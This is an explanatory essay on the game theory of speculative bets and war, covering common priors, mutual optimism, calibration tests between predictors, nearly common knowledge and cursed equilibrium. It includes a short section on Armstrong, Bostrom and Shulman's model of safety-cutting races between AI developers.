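Once the responder rejects 0.3, the proposer knows that the responder is strong. The proposer would then rather give up 0.7 and keep 0.3 than fight for an expected 0.1. Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that war happens here only because the model does not allow another offer. If it did, the proposer would make one before the fighting started.

Slantchev and Tarar answer that if the proposer always followed a rejection with an offer of 0.7, a weak responder would also reject 0.3 to get the better offer. Rejection would then no longer show that the responder was strong, and the proposer, still thinking the responder equally likely to be weak or strong, would have no reason to raise its offer. The proposer can learn from a rejection only if rejecting carries a real risk of war.

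They add that with more than two types, the proposer may still be optimistic after a rejection. Suppose the responder is equally likely to have a 25, 50 or 75 percent chance of winning, and fighting costs each side 0.1. The proposer's best offer is 0.15, which only the weakest type accepts. After a rejection, the other two types are equally likely. If the proposer unexpectedly got one more chance, it would offer 0.4, which the strongest type would reject, instead of the 0.65 that would guarantee peace.

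Other ways of showing strength have the same difficulty. A strong government can mobilise its army or make public threats, but these persuade an opponent only if a weak government would find them too risky to copy. Slantchev and Tarar therefore treat such *costly signalling* as another route from optimism to war. Two governments can still fight after fully correcting each other's beliefs, because the steps they took to do so committed them to war.

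### Two objections to the no-war theorem

Slantchev and Tarar also attack the 2007 theorem, objecting that it lets one side impose peace on the other. For example, suppose both sides know that war is worth 0.25 to each of them and that the only settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The side that gets 0.2 would prefer war, but under the theorem's rules, the other side can choose to negotiate, and the settlement takes effect. War is avoided even though neither side has any private information to learn from. If governments had this power, they write, the United States could have defeated the Iraqi insurgency by declining to fight it.

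Their other objection is that the theorem does not let the terms of peace depend on how the two sides behave. They show that letting the terms depend even slightly on behavior can make war possible again. Suppose the first side is unsure whether its opponent is content with the settlement or would rather fight. If the opponent is content, it will give way when the first side stands firm, and the first side gains 0.05 more than the settlement. If the opponent would rather fight, standing firm leads to war, and the first side gets 0.25 instead of a settlement worth 0.8.

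The first side therefore risks 0.55 to gain 0.05. It should stand firm if the chance that the opponent wants to fight is less than 0.05/(0.05 + 0.55), or 1 in 12. If that chance is 5 percent, the first side stands firm and war occurs 5 percent of the time, although either side could have prevented it by choosing to negotiate. Without the extra 0.05, the first side would gain nothing by standing firm, and war would not occur.

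These examples show that the theorem needs both conditions. Slantchev and Tarar go further and claim that its result has nothing to do with beliefs. They point out that when the terms don't depend on behaviour, the uninformed side negotiates however confident it is that its opponent is content. But it does so because of the inference that Alice makes about Bob. Standing firm has an effect only if the opponent stands firm too, and the opponent does so only when war would be bad for the uninformed side. The uninformed side has already considered what the opponent's choice would reveal, so its initial confidence doesn't affect its decision.

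Slantchev and Tarar accept that the theorem fits bets and trades. Two trading programs that can each refuse a sale are like players under the mutual-consent rule. If one program can damage the other's business until it gets a better price, the two are closer to the governments in the bargaining model.

### Does optimism explain these wars?

Replying in *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War*, Fey and Ramsay (2016) accept that bargaining can end in war but deny that mutual optimism explains it. They argue that Slantchev and Tarar's claim is true by definition. The proposer makes risky offers only when q is below the threshold k, so calling a proposer optimistic when q is below k guarantees that only optimistic proposers cause wars. Nothing else about optimism requires that cutoff.

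They also point out that war becomes less likely as the proposer becomes more optimistic. With the threshold at 2/3, a proposer that puts the chance of a strong responder at 60 percent makes the low offer and fights 60 percent of the time. One that puts it at 10 percent makes the same offer but fights only 10 percent of the time. Both proposers share an accurate prior with the responder, so the second is more confident because it faces strong responders less often.

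Fey and Ramsay also object that the responder knows its true chance of winning. They see no sense in calling a side that knows the odds optimistic, though it can be strong. They argue that mutual optimism requires both sides to have private information.

They therefore change the model slightly. With a very small probability, the proposer is a little stronger or weaker than usual, and only the proposer knows it. War no longer occurs exactly when both sides are optimistic, because weak responders sometimes reject offers and fight. This disproves Slantchev and Tarar's claim of an exact match, but their account of how wars start still largely holds. Weak responders rarely fight when the added uncertainty is small, and the outcome approaches that of the original model as the uncertainty shrinks to zero.

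Greater uncertainty on both sides makes a bigger difference. Suppose that each government is equally likely to be strong or weak. Governments of the same type are equally likely to win, a strong government beats a weak one 80 percent of the time, and war reduces each side's payoff by 0.05. Knowing only its own type, a strong government puts its chance of winning at 65 percent and a weak one at 35 percent. When a weak proposer meets a strong responder, these estimates add to 100 percent, so the two sides do not disagree. Yet Fey and Ramsay prove that in every equilibrium at these values, the strong responder rejects whatever the weak proposer offers.

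A weak proposer could secure peace with a generous enough offer, but the offer would reveal its weakness. It does better to demand more, which a weak responder will accept, and risk conflict with a strong one. Strong proposers, by contrast, want to show their strength by making large demands, which gives somewhat weaker proposers a reason to imitate them.

Fey and Ramsay try several definitions of mutual optimism: that both sides are strong, that their estimated chances of victory add up to more than 1, or that no settlement would satisfy both. Under each definition, they find cases of war without mutual optimism, cases of mutual optimism without war, or both. In one example with a continuous range of strengths, two sides settle even though their estimates add up to slightly more than 1. Many pairs whose estimates leave plenty of room for a settlement go to war.

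They also prove that when both sides have private information about their strength, some risk of war remains unless the responder would rather give up the whole prize than fight. The proof assumes that a responder who receives an unexpectedly large demand attributes it to the type of proposer with the most to gain from making it. War is possible even if the proposer is certain that fighting would go very badly for it, provided that some responders would rather fight than surrender everything.

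The two pairs of researchers answered different questions. Slantchev and Tarar show that private information can lead rational governments to war when they must bargain over the terms of peace, so the 2007 theorem does not cover most international crises. Fey and Ramsay show that such wars do not depend on both sides being optimistic.

Fey and Ramsay set a demanding standard when they ask whether mutual optimism is necessary and sufficient for war, since a cause can be neither. Smoking causes lung cancer, for example, although some smokers never develop it and some non-smokers do. But their finding that the risk of war can fall as optimism rises is harder to dismiss, because we would expect increasing a cause to increase its effect. For predicting war, it matters more whether each side can refuse to fight and what each could gain by bluffing than whether both expect to win.

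### Secret alliances

This is hard to test on real wars because private information rarely leaves a record. Secret alliances are an exception, and Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub study them in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016). A government with a secret ally is stronger than its opponent realises, and historians who later find the treaty can tell what the opponent did not know.

According to a summary in Chicago Policy Review's *Causes of War*, Bas and Schub concluded that bargaining fails when a state's secret capabilities are greater than its opponent expects, and that mutual optimism is a plausible trigger for conflict. In Slantchev and Tarar's model, a responder that looks weak could be strong because it has a hidden ally. The proposer would then offer terms that suit a weak opponent, and the responder would reject them.

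This supports the idea that private information about strength contributes to war. It cannot settle the dispute over optimism, because a proposer would make the low offer whether it was taking a sensible risk or ignoring what its opponent may know. Governments may also seek secret allies because they already expect a fight, so a link between secret alliances and war would not by itself show whether the alliance or the expectation of war came first.

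### When outsiders bear the loss

In every contest so far, the two sides together have lost more than they gained. Now suppose that a sponsor pays each dice player 0.15 per contest, while people outside the game lose a total of 2. The mutual-consent rule still applies. After the fee of 0.05, each player gains 0.10 by competing, not counting the 1 that the loser pays the winner.

The players' payoffs from a contest now add up to +0.2. The no-trade proof required this sum to be negative, so it no longer applies. Two players with 6s will both join, tie and collect 0.10 each. A player with a 5 still declines, since she would lose 0.90 to a 6.

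The protection weakens gradually as the reward grows. With a small reward, players join only on a 6, so they compete in 1 of every 36 rounds. Larger rewards allow equilibria in which they also join on lower numbers.

| Both players join on | Reward needed, after paying the fee | Share of rounds with a contest |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | more than 0 | 1/36 |
| 5 or more | at least 0.50 | 4/36 |
| 4 or more | at least 0.67 | 9/36 |
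| 3 or more | at least 0.75 | 16/36 |
| 2 or more | at least 0.80 | 25/36 |
| any number | at least 0.83 | 36/36 |

For players to join on 5 or more, for example, the reward has to make up for the half of contests that a 5 loses to a 6. If the net reward is above 1, a player would join even if she were certain to lose. Under the either-side rule, any reward above the fee produces a contest in every round, because even a player with a 1 would now like to tie with another 1.

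These contests can benefit both players, so they are not cases of mutual optimism. The players may understand each other perfectly. The people who lose 2 would refuse if asked, but the rules require only the players' consent.

### Races between AI developers

A race between AI developers has a similar structure. The developer that finishes first gets the profit or prestige, while much of the damage from an unsafe system would fall on people who had no say in its release. Each developer also knows more about its own progress than about its rivals'.

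Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race in *Racing to the Precipice* (2016). Each team has a capability level and chooses a safety level, s, between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

The smallest version has two teams, each with a capability drawn at random between 0 and 1 that only it knows. A team gets 1 if it wins safely and 0 if it loses or causes a disaster. Harm to everyone else does not affect its payoff.

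If the rival always sets its safety at half its capability, its score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 0.5. A team with capability c that chooses safety s then wins with probability 2(c − s) and succeeds safely with probability 2s(c − s), which is highest when s = c/2. The team therefore also sets its safety at half its capability, so both teams doing this is an equilibrium. The winner's average capability is 2/3, so its average safety is 1/3 and two races in three end in disaster.

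If both teams had taken full precautions, the more capable one would still have won, without a disaster, and each team's chance of winning safely would have been 1/2 instead of 1/6. Neither team has misjudged its rival, but each gains by cutting safety a little if the other does not. The chance of disaster rises with the number of teams. With n teams, each sets its safety at c/n, and the chance of disaster is n/(n + 1), or five in six with five teams.

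Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman report that giving the teams more information, about their rivals or themselves, increases the danger. The size of the increase depends on how far apart the teams' capabilities can be. When capabilities range from 0 to 1, the two-team race ends in disaster two times in three, whether progress is private or public. When they range from 0 to 4, the chance of disaster is about 8 percent if each team knows only its own progress and about 23 percent if both teams' progress is public.

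With public information, the leader can stay ahead only if its precautions are no larger than its lead, so a highly capable team with a close rival cuts its safety sharply. With private information, any team with capability of at least 2 takes full precautions, because it does not know whether it has a close rival and would lose more by cutting safety than it would gain from a better chance of winning.

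## What happens without a common prior or common knowledge

Alice and Bob now bet 1 on a tennis match instead of the dice, and each still pays a fee of 0.05. Neither has any private information. They back different players, and each thinks their own player has a 60 percent chance of winning. Each therefore expects to gain 0.6 − 0.4 − 0.05 = 0.15, so both bet. Their expected gains add up to 0.30, but together they will lose 0.10 whoever wins.

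In the dice game, Alice learned from Bob's willingness to play that his number was high. She learns nothing from his willingness to make the tennis bet, because she already knew which player he favoured. She thinks he is wrong, and he thinks the same about her.

Milgrom and Stokey's theorem allows such disagreement, but it applies only after people have made every deal they want based on their initial opinions, which Alice and Bob have not yet done.

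The result of the dice game can hold even when the players disagree a good deal about the odds. Suppose each player thinks the other's die favours low numbers. A player holding the lowest number on which either of them joins can at best tie, and so loses at least the fee, however rare that player thinks high numbers are. So neither player joins on that number, and the same argument then rules out each higher number, as before.

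The players will compete again only if they disagree about who wins when both numbers are known. Suppose an umpire now settles ties by tossing a coin, and each player thinks he or she has a 60 percent chance of winning the toss. With two 6s, each again expects to gain 0.15, so both can join in equilibrium. A player with a 5 still declines because he or she would lose to a 6. The players therefore compete only when both have 6s, which happens in 1 of every 36 rounds.

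### Without a common prior, there is always a bet

The no-trade theorems show that a common prior rules out any bet for which it is common knowledge that everyone expects to gain. The converse also holds when the number of possible states is finite, so if no such bet exists, there is a common prior. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (Hellman, 2013) states both results together. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) traces the converse to Stephen Morris's 1991 doctoral thesis and to independent work by Yossi Feinberg a few years later.

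One of their examples has four states and two players who disagree in only one place.

| True state | Player 1 believes | Player 2 believes | Player 1's payoff | Player 2's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2, equally likely | 1 or 4, equally likely | +2 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 or 2, equally likely | certainly 2 | −1 | +1 |
| 3 | 3 or 4, equally likely | certainly 2 | +4 | −4 |
| 4 | 3 or 4, equally likely | 1 or 4, equally likely | −3 | +3 |

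Player 1 expects a gain of 0.5 in every state. Player 2 expects a gain of 0.5 in states 1 and 4, and a gain of 1 in states 2 and 3. A fee of 0.05 would not deter either of them.

No single prior fits these beliefs. Player 1 treats states 1 and 2 as equally likely, and states 3 and 4 as equally likely. Player 2 treats states 1 and 4 as equally likely, so a common prior would have to give all four states the same probability. But Player 2 gives state 3 zero probability. If Player 2 instead thought states 2 and 3 were equally likely, a prior of 1/4 for each state would fit both players, and no such bet would exist.

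The general proof is geometric. A player's beliefs are compatible with many priors, one for each way of weighting that player's information cells, and these priors form a convex set, meaning one with no dents or holes. If two players' sets have no point in common, a flat surface can separate them. This surface corresponds to a list of payoffs, one for each state, whose average is positive under all of the first player's priors and negative under all of the second's. The first player therefore expects to gain by receiving these payoffs and the second by paying them, so both want to make the bet.

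A common prior protects the players only in states to which it gives positive probability. Hellman and Pintér describe two players who agree about states 1 and 2 but not about states 3 and 4. A prior that puts all its probability on states 1 and 2 technically fits both players' beliefs, but they would still bet if the true state were 3 or 4.

### What counts as a prior in a trained system

A neural network contains no list of probabilities that one could extract as its prior, but the theorem does not need one. Hellman and Pintér argue that agents act only on the beliefs they hold after seeing their evidence. Two agents with different priors may still arrive at beliefs that a shared prior could have produced, and they will then behave as if they had shared it.

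Two trained systems may disagree because they have seen different data or because they learn differently from the same data. Suppose two forecasting programs train on different halves of the same records. If they would make the same forecasts after training on all the records, each half works like private information. If they would still disagree, the differences in their architectures or learning rules act like different priors.

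In simple cases the correspondence is exact. Suppose two programs estimate a coin's chance of landing heads. The first adds one imaginary head and one imaginary tail to the tosses it has observed, and the second adds ten of each. After a single head, the first estimates the chance of another head as 2/3 and the second as 11/21, or about 52 percent. Both follow Bayes' rule, but with different priors. The first program's prior makes every bias equally likely, like the prior of the people in Aumann's example, while the second's favors a nearly fair coin.

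Other systems have beliefs that no prior could produce. Suppose a forecaster gives an event a 50 percent chance before seeing any evidence, but at least 60 percent after every possible observation. Anyone could pay the forecaster 0.50 for a ticket worth 1 if the event happens, then sell it back for 0.60 once the forecaster has seen the evidence. Hellman and Pintér prove that an agent can be exploited this way exactly when its initial probabilities are not a weighted average of its later ones.

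### Why more evidence may not bring agreement

Economists often justify the common prior by arguing that people who see enough of the same evidence should end up agreeing, whatever they believed at first. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that they can still disagree if they are even slightly unsure how to interpret the evidence.

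In their simplest example, a machine is in state A or state B, and Alice and Bob watch the same endless series of readings, each an "a" or a "b". Alice initially gives state A a chance of 1/3, and Bob gives it 2/3. Each is 99 percent sure that the readings match the state at some steady rate, which Alice expects to be between 69.75 and 70.25 percent and Bob expects to be between 70.75 and 71.25 percent. Each also allows a 1 percent chance that the readings are unrelated to the state and could settle at any frequency.

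| Long-run share of "a" readings | Alice's probability of state A | Bob's probability of state A |
|---|---|---|
| 71% | 1/3 | almost 1 |
| 70% | almost 1 | 2/3 |
| 30% | almost 0 | 2/3 |
| 29% | 1/3 | almost 0 |
| outside both their ranges | 1/3 | 2/3 |

If 70 percent of the readings are "a", Alice sees the frequency she expected and becomes almost certain of A. Bob did not expect this frequency, so he concludes that the readings are meaningless and keeps his original opinion. In every row, their final probabilities for A differ by about a third or more. Before they see any readings, each is about 99 percent sure of learning the truth and about as sure that the other will not.

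Alice and Bob each know how the other interprets the readings, so they can bet on their disagreement. In the second row, Bob could sell Alice a ticket for 5/6 that pays 1 in state A. Each would expect to gain about 0.17 before the fee.

The frequencies in this example are artificially precise, but the kind of doubt it describes is common. If inspectors find nuclear residue at three sites in a country, they will suspect a secret weapons programme, but if they find it everywhere, they will start to doubt their instruments. Two inspectors may start to doubt their instruments at different times.

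Acemoglu and colleagues prove that arbitrarily small doubts of some kind can produce lasting disagreement in any model of this type, though not every small doubt does. In their main class of examples, agreement fails when the probability that people assign to surprising frequencies falls off slowly, and holds when it falls off as quickly as in a normal distribution. Even when agreement eventually fails, the two people's beliefs may stay close for a long time first.

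They also still agree about the readings. In the example, both Alice and Bob end up correctly predicting how often the next reading will be an "a". A developer who compared two such systems only on these predictions would find no difference between them, although they disagreed completely about the state that a bet depends on.

### Testing two predictors for a common prior

A predictor is *calibrated* if the events it gives a 70 percent chance happen 70 percent of the time, and likewise for every other probability. Checking this normally requires knowing what happened. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that comparing two predictors' forecasts is sometimes enough to tell that at least one of them is not calibrated.

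Two predictors are *mutually calibrated* if some pattern of outcomes would make both calibrated at once. Such a pattern works like a common prior, and each forecast works like the belief an agent would form from that prior after seeing its own evidence.

In one example, two predictors estimate the chance that an investment will double in value. The first gives 10 percent in half of all cases and 70 percent in the other half, an average of 40 percent. The second always gives 50 percent. If the first is calibrated, the investment doubles in 40 percent of cases, and if the second is calibrated, it doubles in 50 percent, so they cannot both be calibrated.

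A middleman can profit from the contradiction by making a separate bet with each predictor. The second predictor receives 0.52 if the investment doubles and pays 0.50 if it does not. With a forecast of 10 percent, the first predictor pays 0.90 if the investment doubles and receives 0.12 if it does not. With a forecast of 70 percent, it pays 0.30 if the investment doubles and receives 0.72 if it does not. Given its own forecast, each predictor expects a small gain from its bet.

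| First predictor's forecast | Middleman's profit if the investment doubles | Middleman's profit if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.90 − 0.52 = +0.38 | 0.50 − 0.12 = +0.38 |
| 70% | 0.30 − 0.52 = −0.22 | 0.50 − 0.72 = −0.22 |

The two forecasts are equally common, so the middleman makes an average of 0.08 per case, however the investment turns out. This is a case of mutual optimism in which the predictors together lose the amount that the middleman gains.

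The test shows that something is wrong but not which predictor is at fault. Kong and colleagues therefore assume that one of them, usually the weaker, is calibrated, and adjust the other's forecasts as little as possible to make them consistent with it. In the example, the first predictor's forecasts rise to 20 and 80 percent. If the second predictor's 50 percent is right on average, the adjustment lowers the first predictor's mean squared error by 0.01, regardless of which investments double.

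The method was tested on three families of language models with about 8 billion parameters each. Models trained further to follow instructions tend to be more accurate but overconfident, so the method corrects them using the versions from before that training. On common multiple-choice tests, this cut the average gap between confidence and accuracy by more than 40 percent.

Passing the test proves little by itself, because two predictors that always predict 50 percent are mutually calibrated even if the event always happens. Predictors can fail the test even when their average predictions match. Suppose one predicts 20 percent whenever the other predicts 40, and 80 percent whenever the other predicts 60, and the two cases are equally common. Both average 50 percent, but in each case at least one prediction must be wrong.

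*Feasible Joint Posterior Beliefs* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2020) considers any number of agents forecasting whether an event happens. It shows that a pattern of forecasts can come from a common prior if and only if no middleman can profit on average from trades in which no agent expects to lose.

They also find a limit on how strongly two agents' beliefs can move in opposite directions. If the event starts with an even chance, the covariance between the agents' probabilities cannot be below −1/32. Covariance is the average product of the two probabilities' distances from their means, and it is negative when one tends to be high while the other is low. If one agent said 75 percent whenever the other said 25 percent, and the reverse equally often, the covariance would be −1/16, which is below the limit.

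A simple example reaches the limit. Bob receives a report that is right three times in four, so he puts the chance of the event at either 75 or 25 percent. Alice learns the truth whenever his report is wrong, and otherwise learns nothing and stays at 50 percent. A quarter of the time, Alice is certain of the truth and Bob thinks the opposite is more likely. The product of their deviations from 50 percent is then (1/2) × (−1/4) = −1/8. It is zero the rest of the time, so the average is −1/32.

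In this arrangement, Bob can be 75 percent confident of an event that Alice knows will not happen, even though the two share a prior. He should still refuse to bet, because Alice wants to bet against him only when his report is wrong. A large disagreement in a single case is therefore not evidence of different priors. Detecting different priors requires comparing the two agents' forecasts over many cases.

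### When knowledge is only nearly common

The economist Ariel Rubinstein introduced the *electronic mail game* in 1989 to show how different nearly common knowledge can be from common knowledge. Two players each choose to act or wait. On ordinary days, each gets 1 if both wait. Less often, there is an opportunity, and each gets 1 if both act. Anyone who acts alone loses 2, and all other payoffs are 0.

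Only Player 1 can see whether there is an opportunity. If there is, her computer emails Player 2. His computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 1 percent chance of getting lost, which ends the exchange. Each player sees only how many messages his or her own computer sent.

Suppose Player 1 waits on ordinary days. If Player 2 receives nothing, it is almost certainly an ordinary day, so he waits too.

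Now suppose Player 1 sends one message and gets no reply. The chance that her message was lost was 1 percent. The chance that it arrived but the reply was lost was 0.99 × 1 percent, or 0.99 percent. So it is slightly more likely that Player 2 received nothing and will wait. If Player 1 acts, she has a more than even chance of losing 2 and otherwise gains at most 1, so she waits.

Player 2 has the same problem if he sends one confirmation and hears nothing back. The argument repeats at every step, so both players wait even after a hundred messages. If someone announced the opportunity while both players were in the same room, they could both act.

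Also in 1989, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet offered a better measure of how close people are to common knowledge. A fact is *common p-belief* if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone else does, and so on without end. In the electronic mail game, the opportunity never becomes common p-belief for any p much above one half, however many messages get through, because a player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely than not that their last message failed to arrive.

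Monderer and Samet proved that if two people share a prior, and their probabilities for an event are common p-belief, those probabilities can differ by at most 2(1 − p). When Alice thinks she is in a situation where this common p-belief holds, she is right at least a fraction p of the time. Her probability for the event is therefore within 1 − p of how often the event happens across all such situations. The same is true of Bob, so their probabilities can differ by at most twice that amount.

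If p is 95 percent, their probabilities can differ by at most 10 points. In the tennis bet, Alice gives her player a 60 percent chance of winning, and Bob gives that player 40 percent. If they shared a prior, those estimates could be common p-belief only if p were 90 percent or less. With a fee of 0.05, both find an even-money bet attractive only if their estimates are more than 5 points apart, so common belief at 97.5 percent is enough to prevent the bet.

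Small doubts about how the other player reasons can have a bigger effect. Suppose that in the original dice game, each player has a 1 percent chance of being naive and joining on a 4, 5 or 6. Otherwise the player is careful and thinks about what the other's choice reveals. Both players know these odds.

A careful player with a 6 now has a reason to join, because they could beat a naive opponent with a 4 or 5. If no other careful player ever joined, they would gain by joining. If every careful player joined on a 6, there would be too many ties for joining to be worthwhile. In equilibrium, careful players join on about 37 percent of their 6s. If the chance of meeting a naive player is above about 2.6 percent, they join on every 6.

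Two careful players who each hope the other is naive can therefore both join with a 6, tie, and pay the fee for nothing. Either would refuse if she knew the other was careful, because she would then expect to face only a 6.

#### When the enemy may know your secret

A government may know its own weakness without knowing whether the enemy has discovered it. *What the Enemy Knows* (Chadefaux, 2018) studies how this uncertainty affects war.

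In a simplified case with the bargaining numbers from before, two governments dispute a prize worth 1, and war costs each of them 0.1. The first government makes a single offer. It is usually strong, with an 80 percent chance of winning a war, but this time it is weak and has only a 40 percent chance. The second government assumes the first is strong unless spies report otherwise.

If the second government thinks its opponent is strong, it expects about 0.1 from war and will accept an offer of 0.1. If it knows its opponent is weak, it expects 0.5 and will reject anything less. The weak government can therefore offer 0.5 and be sure of keeping 0.5, or it can bluff by offering 0.1. The bluff leaves it with 0.9 if the second government thinks it is strong, and 0.3 if the second government knows it is weak and goes to war. If these are equally likely, bluffing yields 0.6 on average, so the weak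 government bluffs.

When war follows, both governments know exactly how strong each side is. They fight because the first did not know that the second knew.

In Chadefaux's model, the second side has a private estimate of how likely its opponent is to be weak, and the opponent has to guess that estimate. Chadefaux shows that a version with two rounds of offers has no equilibrium that guarantees peace, so another chance to make an offer does not necessarily prevent war.

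*Reputations for Resolve and Higher-Order Beliefs in Crisis Bargaining* (Dafoe, Zwetsloot and Cebul, 2021) describes a similar dependence in displays of determination. If one side comes to think the other is more determined, it may become less determined itself, which may encourage the other side further.

### Which errors the no-war theorem can survive

The theorem against war assumed that each side draws every possible inference from its information. Fey and Ramsay prove that the conclusion still holds for some agents who do not. The sides must still share a prior, and war must still be a public event. No side may ever rule out the true state, and each side's information must be *nested*, meaning that any two of its information cells either share no states or one contains the other.

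Some inattentive agents meet these conditions, including the scientists who drew no conclusion from the absence of gamma rays. Their information is nested because their cell when the rays appear lies inside their larger cell when there are none. A leader who believes good news and ignores bad news also has nested information.

A leader who ignores a bad report is left with the odds that held before it arrived. Both sides agree on those odds, and at those odds they cannot both expect to gain from a costly fight, so ignoring bad news does not cause the kind of optimism that leads to war. The proof uses this by taking only the largest cells within the set of states where war occurs. These cells don't overlap, so the averaging works as before.

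Overlapping cells can break the theorem. Fey and Ramsay's example has four states. Country 2 can tell only whether the state is 4.

| State | Probability | Winner of a war | States Country 1 considers possible | Country 1's estimate of its chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2/8 | Country 2 | 1 and 2 | 60% |
| 2 | 3/8 | Country 1 | 2 | 100% |
| 3 | 2/8 | Country 2 | 2 and 3 | 60% |
| 4 | 1/8 | Country 1 | 4 | 100% |

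Suppose a settlement would divide the prize equally and war would cost each country 0.05. In states 1 to 3, Country 1 values war at 0.55 or more. Country 2 knows only that the state is not 4, so it estimates its chance of winning at 4/7 and values war at about 0.52. Both prefer war to a settlement worth 0.5, so they fight in all three states.

Country 1's true chance of winning across those states is only 3/7. It overestimates this chance because it also considers state 2, where it wins, possible when the true state is 1 or 3. If Country 1 considered states 1, 2 and 3 all possible when the true state was 3, its information would be nested and there would be no war.

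The agent makes much the same mistake as the scientists. In states 1 and 3, it fails to notice that it would have known if the state were 2. Unlike the scientists, it can also rule out state 3 when the state is 1, and state 1 when the state is 3, which leaves it with two overlapping cells, {1, 2} and {2, 3}. Whether an inattentive agent is safe therefore depends on what else it notices.

An agent that rules out the true state can go to war because of that mistake, and the mistake can also mislead others. In Hellman's example, two traders, Anne and Bob, try to learn which of nine equally likely states is true. A company's earnings will rise in states 4 and 9. Each trader buys shares if they put the chance of a rise at 30 percent or more, and otherwise sells.

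The true state is 2. Anne learns that it is between 1 and 4, puts the chance of a rise at 1/4 and sells. Bob should learn that it is between 1 and 3, but he relies on a faulty device that reports 4 to 6. He puts the chance of a rise at 1/3 and buys.

Anne knows what Bob's device is supposed to report, but not that it is broken. With a working device, he would not have bought in states 1 to 3, so she concludes from his purchase that the state is 4, and she buys the next day as well. Thinking about what another agent's willingness to act reveals protects Alice in the dice game, but it replaces Anne's correct belief with a false one because she trusts Bob's information too much.

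Fey and Ramsay also prove that every game in which agents share a prior but process information imperfectly is equivalent to one in which they reason perfectly from different priors, and vice versa, so these are two descriptions of the same behaviour. They prefer the first because it explains where the disagreement comes from. But if two trained systems accept a bet that leaves them both worse off, an observer cannot tell from their choices alone whether they started from different priors or misread their evidence.

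## What happens when agents do not learn from each other's choices

Suppose Alice and Bob share a prior and read their own dice correctly, but each only partly uses what the other's willingness to play reveals. Economists call this failing *cursedness*, after the winner's curse in auctions. *Cursed Equilibrium* (Eyster and Rabin, 2005) measures it with a number, χ, which ranges from 0 for a player who makes the full inference to 1 for a player who makes none, like the naive player who joins on a 4, 5 or 6.

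### Cursed equilibrium

A cursed player correctly predicts how often the other player will take each action. Her mistake is to think that those actions depend less on the other's private information than they do. If the other player takes action a, she believes that the other's type is t with probability

(1 − χ) × P(t | a) + χ × P(t).

Here P(t) is the probability she gave t before considering the action, and P(t | a) is the probability Bayes' rule gives t once she considers the action. In a *χ-cursed equilibrium*, every type of every player chooses the best action given beliefs of this form. At χ = 0, this is an ordinary Bayes-Nash equilibrium.

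For example, suppose the mutual-consent rule applies, Bob joins on a 5 or 6, and Alice has a χ of 0.6. She knows he joins a third of the time. When he joins, his number is equally likely to be 5 or 6, but Alice gives each a probability of only 0.4 × 1/2 + 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.3. She gives each number from 1 to 4 a probability of 0.6 × 1/6 = 0.1, although Bob never joins on them.

If Alice has a 5, she thinks she has a 40 percent chance of winning and a 30 percent chance of losing. After the 0.05 fee, the contest seems worth +0.05, so she joins. It is actually worth −0.55, because a 5 can only tie or lose.

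Eyster and Rabin show that a cursed player values each outcome at a weighted average of its true value, with weight 1 − χ, and its naive value, with weight χ. Alice's 5 has a true value of −0.55 and a naive value of +0.45, so with χ = 0.6 she values it at 0.4 × (−0.55) + 0.6 × 0.45 = +0.05. This makes a game with cursed players easier to solve, because one can replace each payoff with this average and look for ordinary equilibria.

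### The highest-die game with cursed players

Suppose both players have the same χ and join only on a 6. If Alice has a 6 and Bob joins, they tie, so the contest's true value is −0.05. Its naive value is +0.783, so the weighted average of the two is −0.05 + 0.833χ, which is positive when χ is above 0.06.

If Alice had a 5, she would be certain to lose to Bob's 6. The true value is −1.05 and the naive value is +0.45, so the weighted average is −1.05 + 1.5χ, which is negative when χ is below 0.70. Joining only on a 6 is therefore an equilibrium when χ is between 0.06 and 0.70. The same calculation gives the other rows of the table.

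| Both players join on | Equilibrium when χ is | Share of rounds with a contest | Joint loss over 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| no number | anything from 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.06 to 0.70 | 1/36 | 0.28 |
| 5 or 6 | 0.55 to 0.90 | 4/36 | 1.11 |
| 4, 5 or 6 | 0.86 to 1 | 9/36 | 2.50 |

Nobody joins on a 3 or lower, because even a naive player expects to lose with those numbers. Some ranges overlap because holding a 5 is better if the other player also joins on 5. At a χ of 0.6, for instance, the players may join on a 5 or only on a 6, depending on what each expects the other to do.

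A small failure of inference therefore permits some harmful contests, and a large one restores the naive outcome, but the damage doesn't grow in proportion to the failure. At a χ of 0.5, players make only half the correct inference, yet they have at most 3 contests in a hundred rounds instead of 25.

With a general fee c, the lower limits for χ in the table become 1.2c, 0.5 + c and 0.8 + 1.2c. If the fee is 0.01, a χ of 0.012 is enough for two players with 6s to compete. A very low fee makes the players' reasoning a less reliable protection, although each contest then wastes very little.

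### Telling cursedness from other errors

A cursed player can look overconfident, since cursed and overconfident players both enter too many contests. Eyster and Rabin distinguish the two with a used-car example. A car is equally likely to be good or worthless, and only the seller knows which. A good car is worth $3,000 to the buyer and $2,000 to the seller. The price is fixed at $1,000, so the seller will sell only if the car is worthless.

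A cursed buyer thinks a car on offer has a χ/2 chance of being good. She values it at $1,500χ, so she buys if χ is above 2/3. She has no private information about the car, so she cannot be overrating any.

Eyster and Rabin also find a difference between cursedness and different priors. When Alice and Bob bet on tennis, each knew that the other would bet, and they could have agreed to it publicly. Cursed players with a common prior cannot trade when it is common knowledge that they will, provided that anyone who is indifferent declines. If both would trade in every situation that either considers possible, neither could learn anything from the other's willingness. Cursed players would then miss nothing by ignoring it, and the ordinary no-trade theorem would apply. So cursedness cannot explain why two agents accept a purely speculative bet regardless of their private information, but different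 priors can.

### Thinking a limited number of steps ahead

Another way to model imperfect reasoning is to limit how many steps ahead each player thinks. In *level-k* models, which economists developed in the 1990s, a level-0 player follows a simple rule, such as choosing at random. A level-1 player chooses the best response to level 0, a level-2 player the best response to level 1, and so on.

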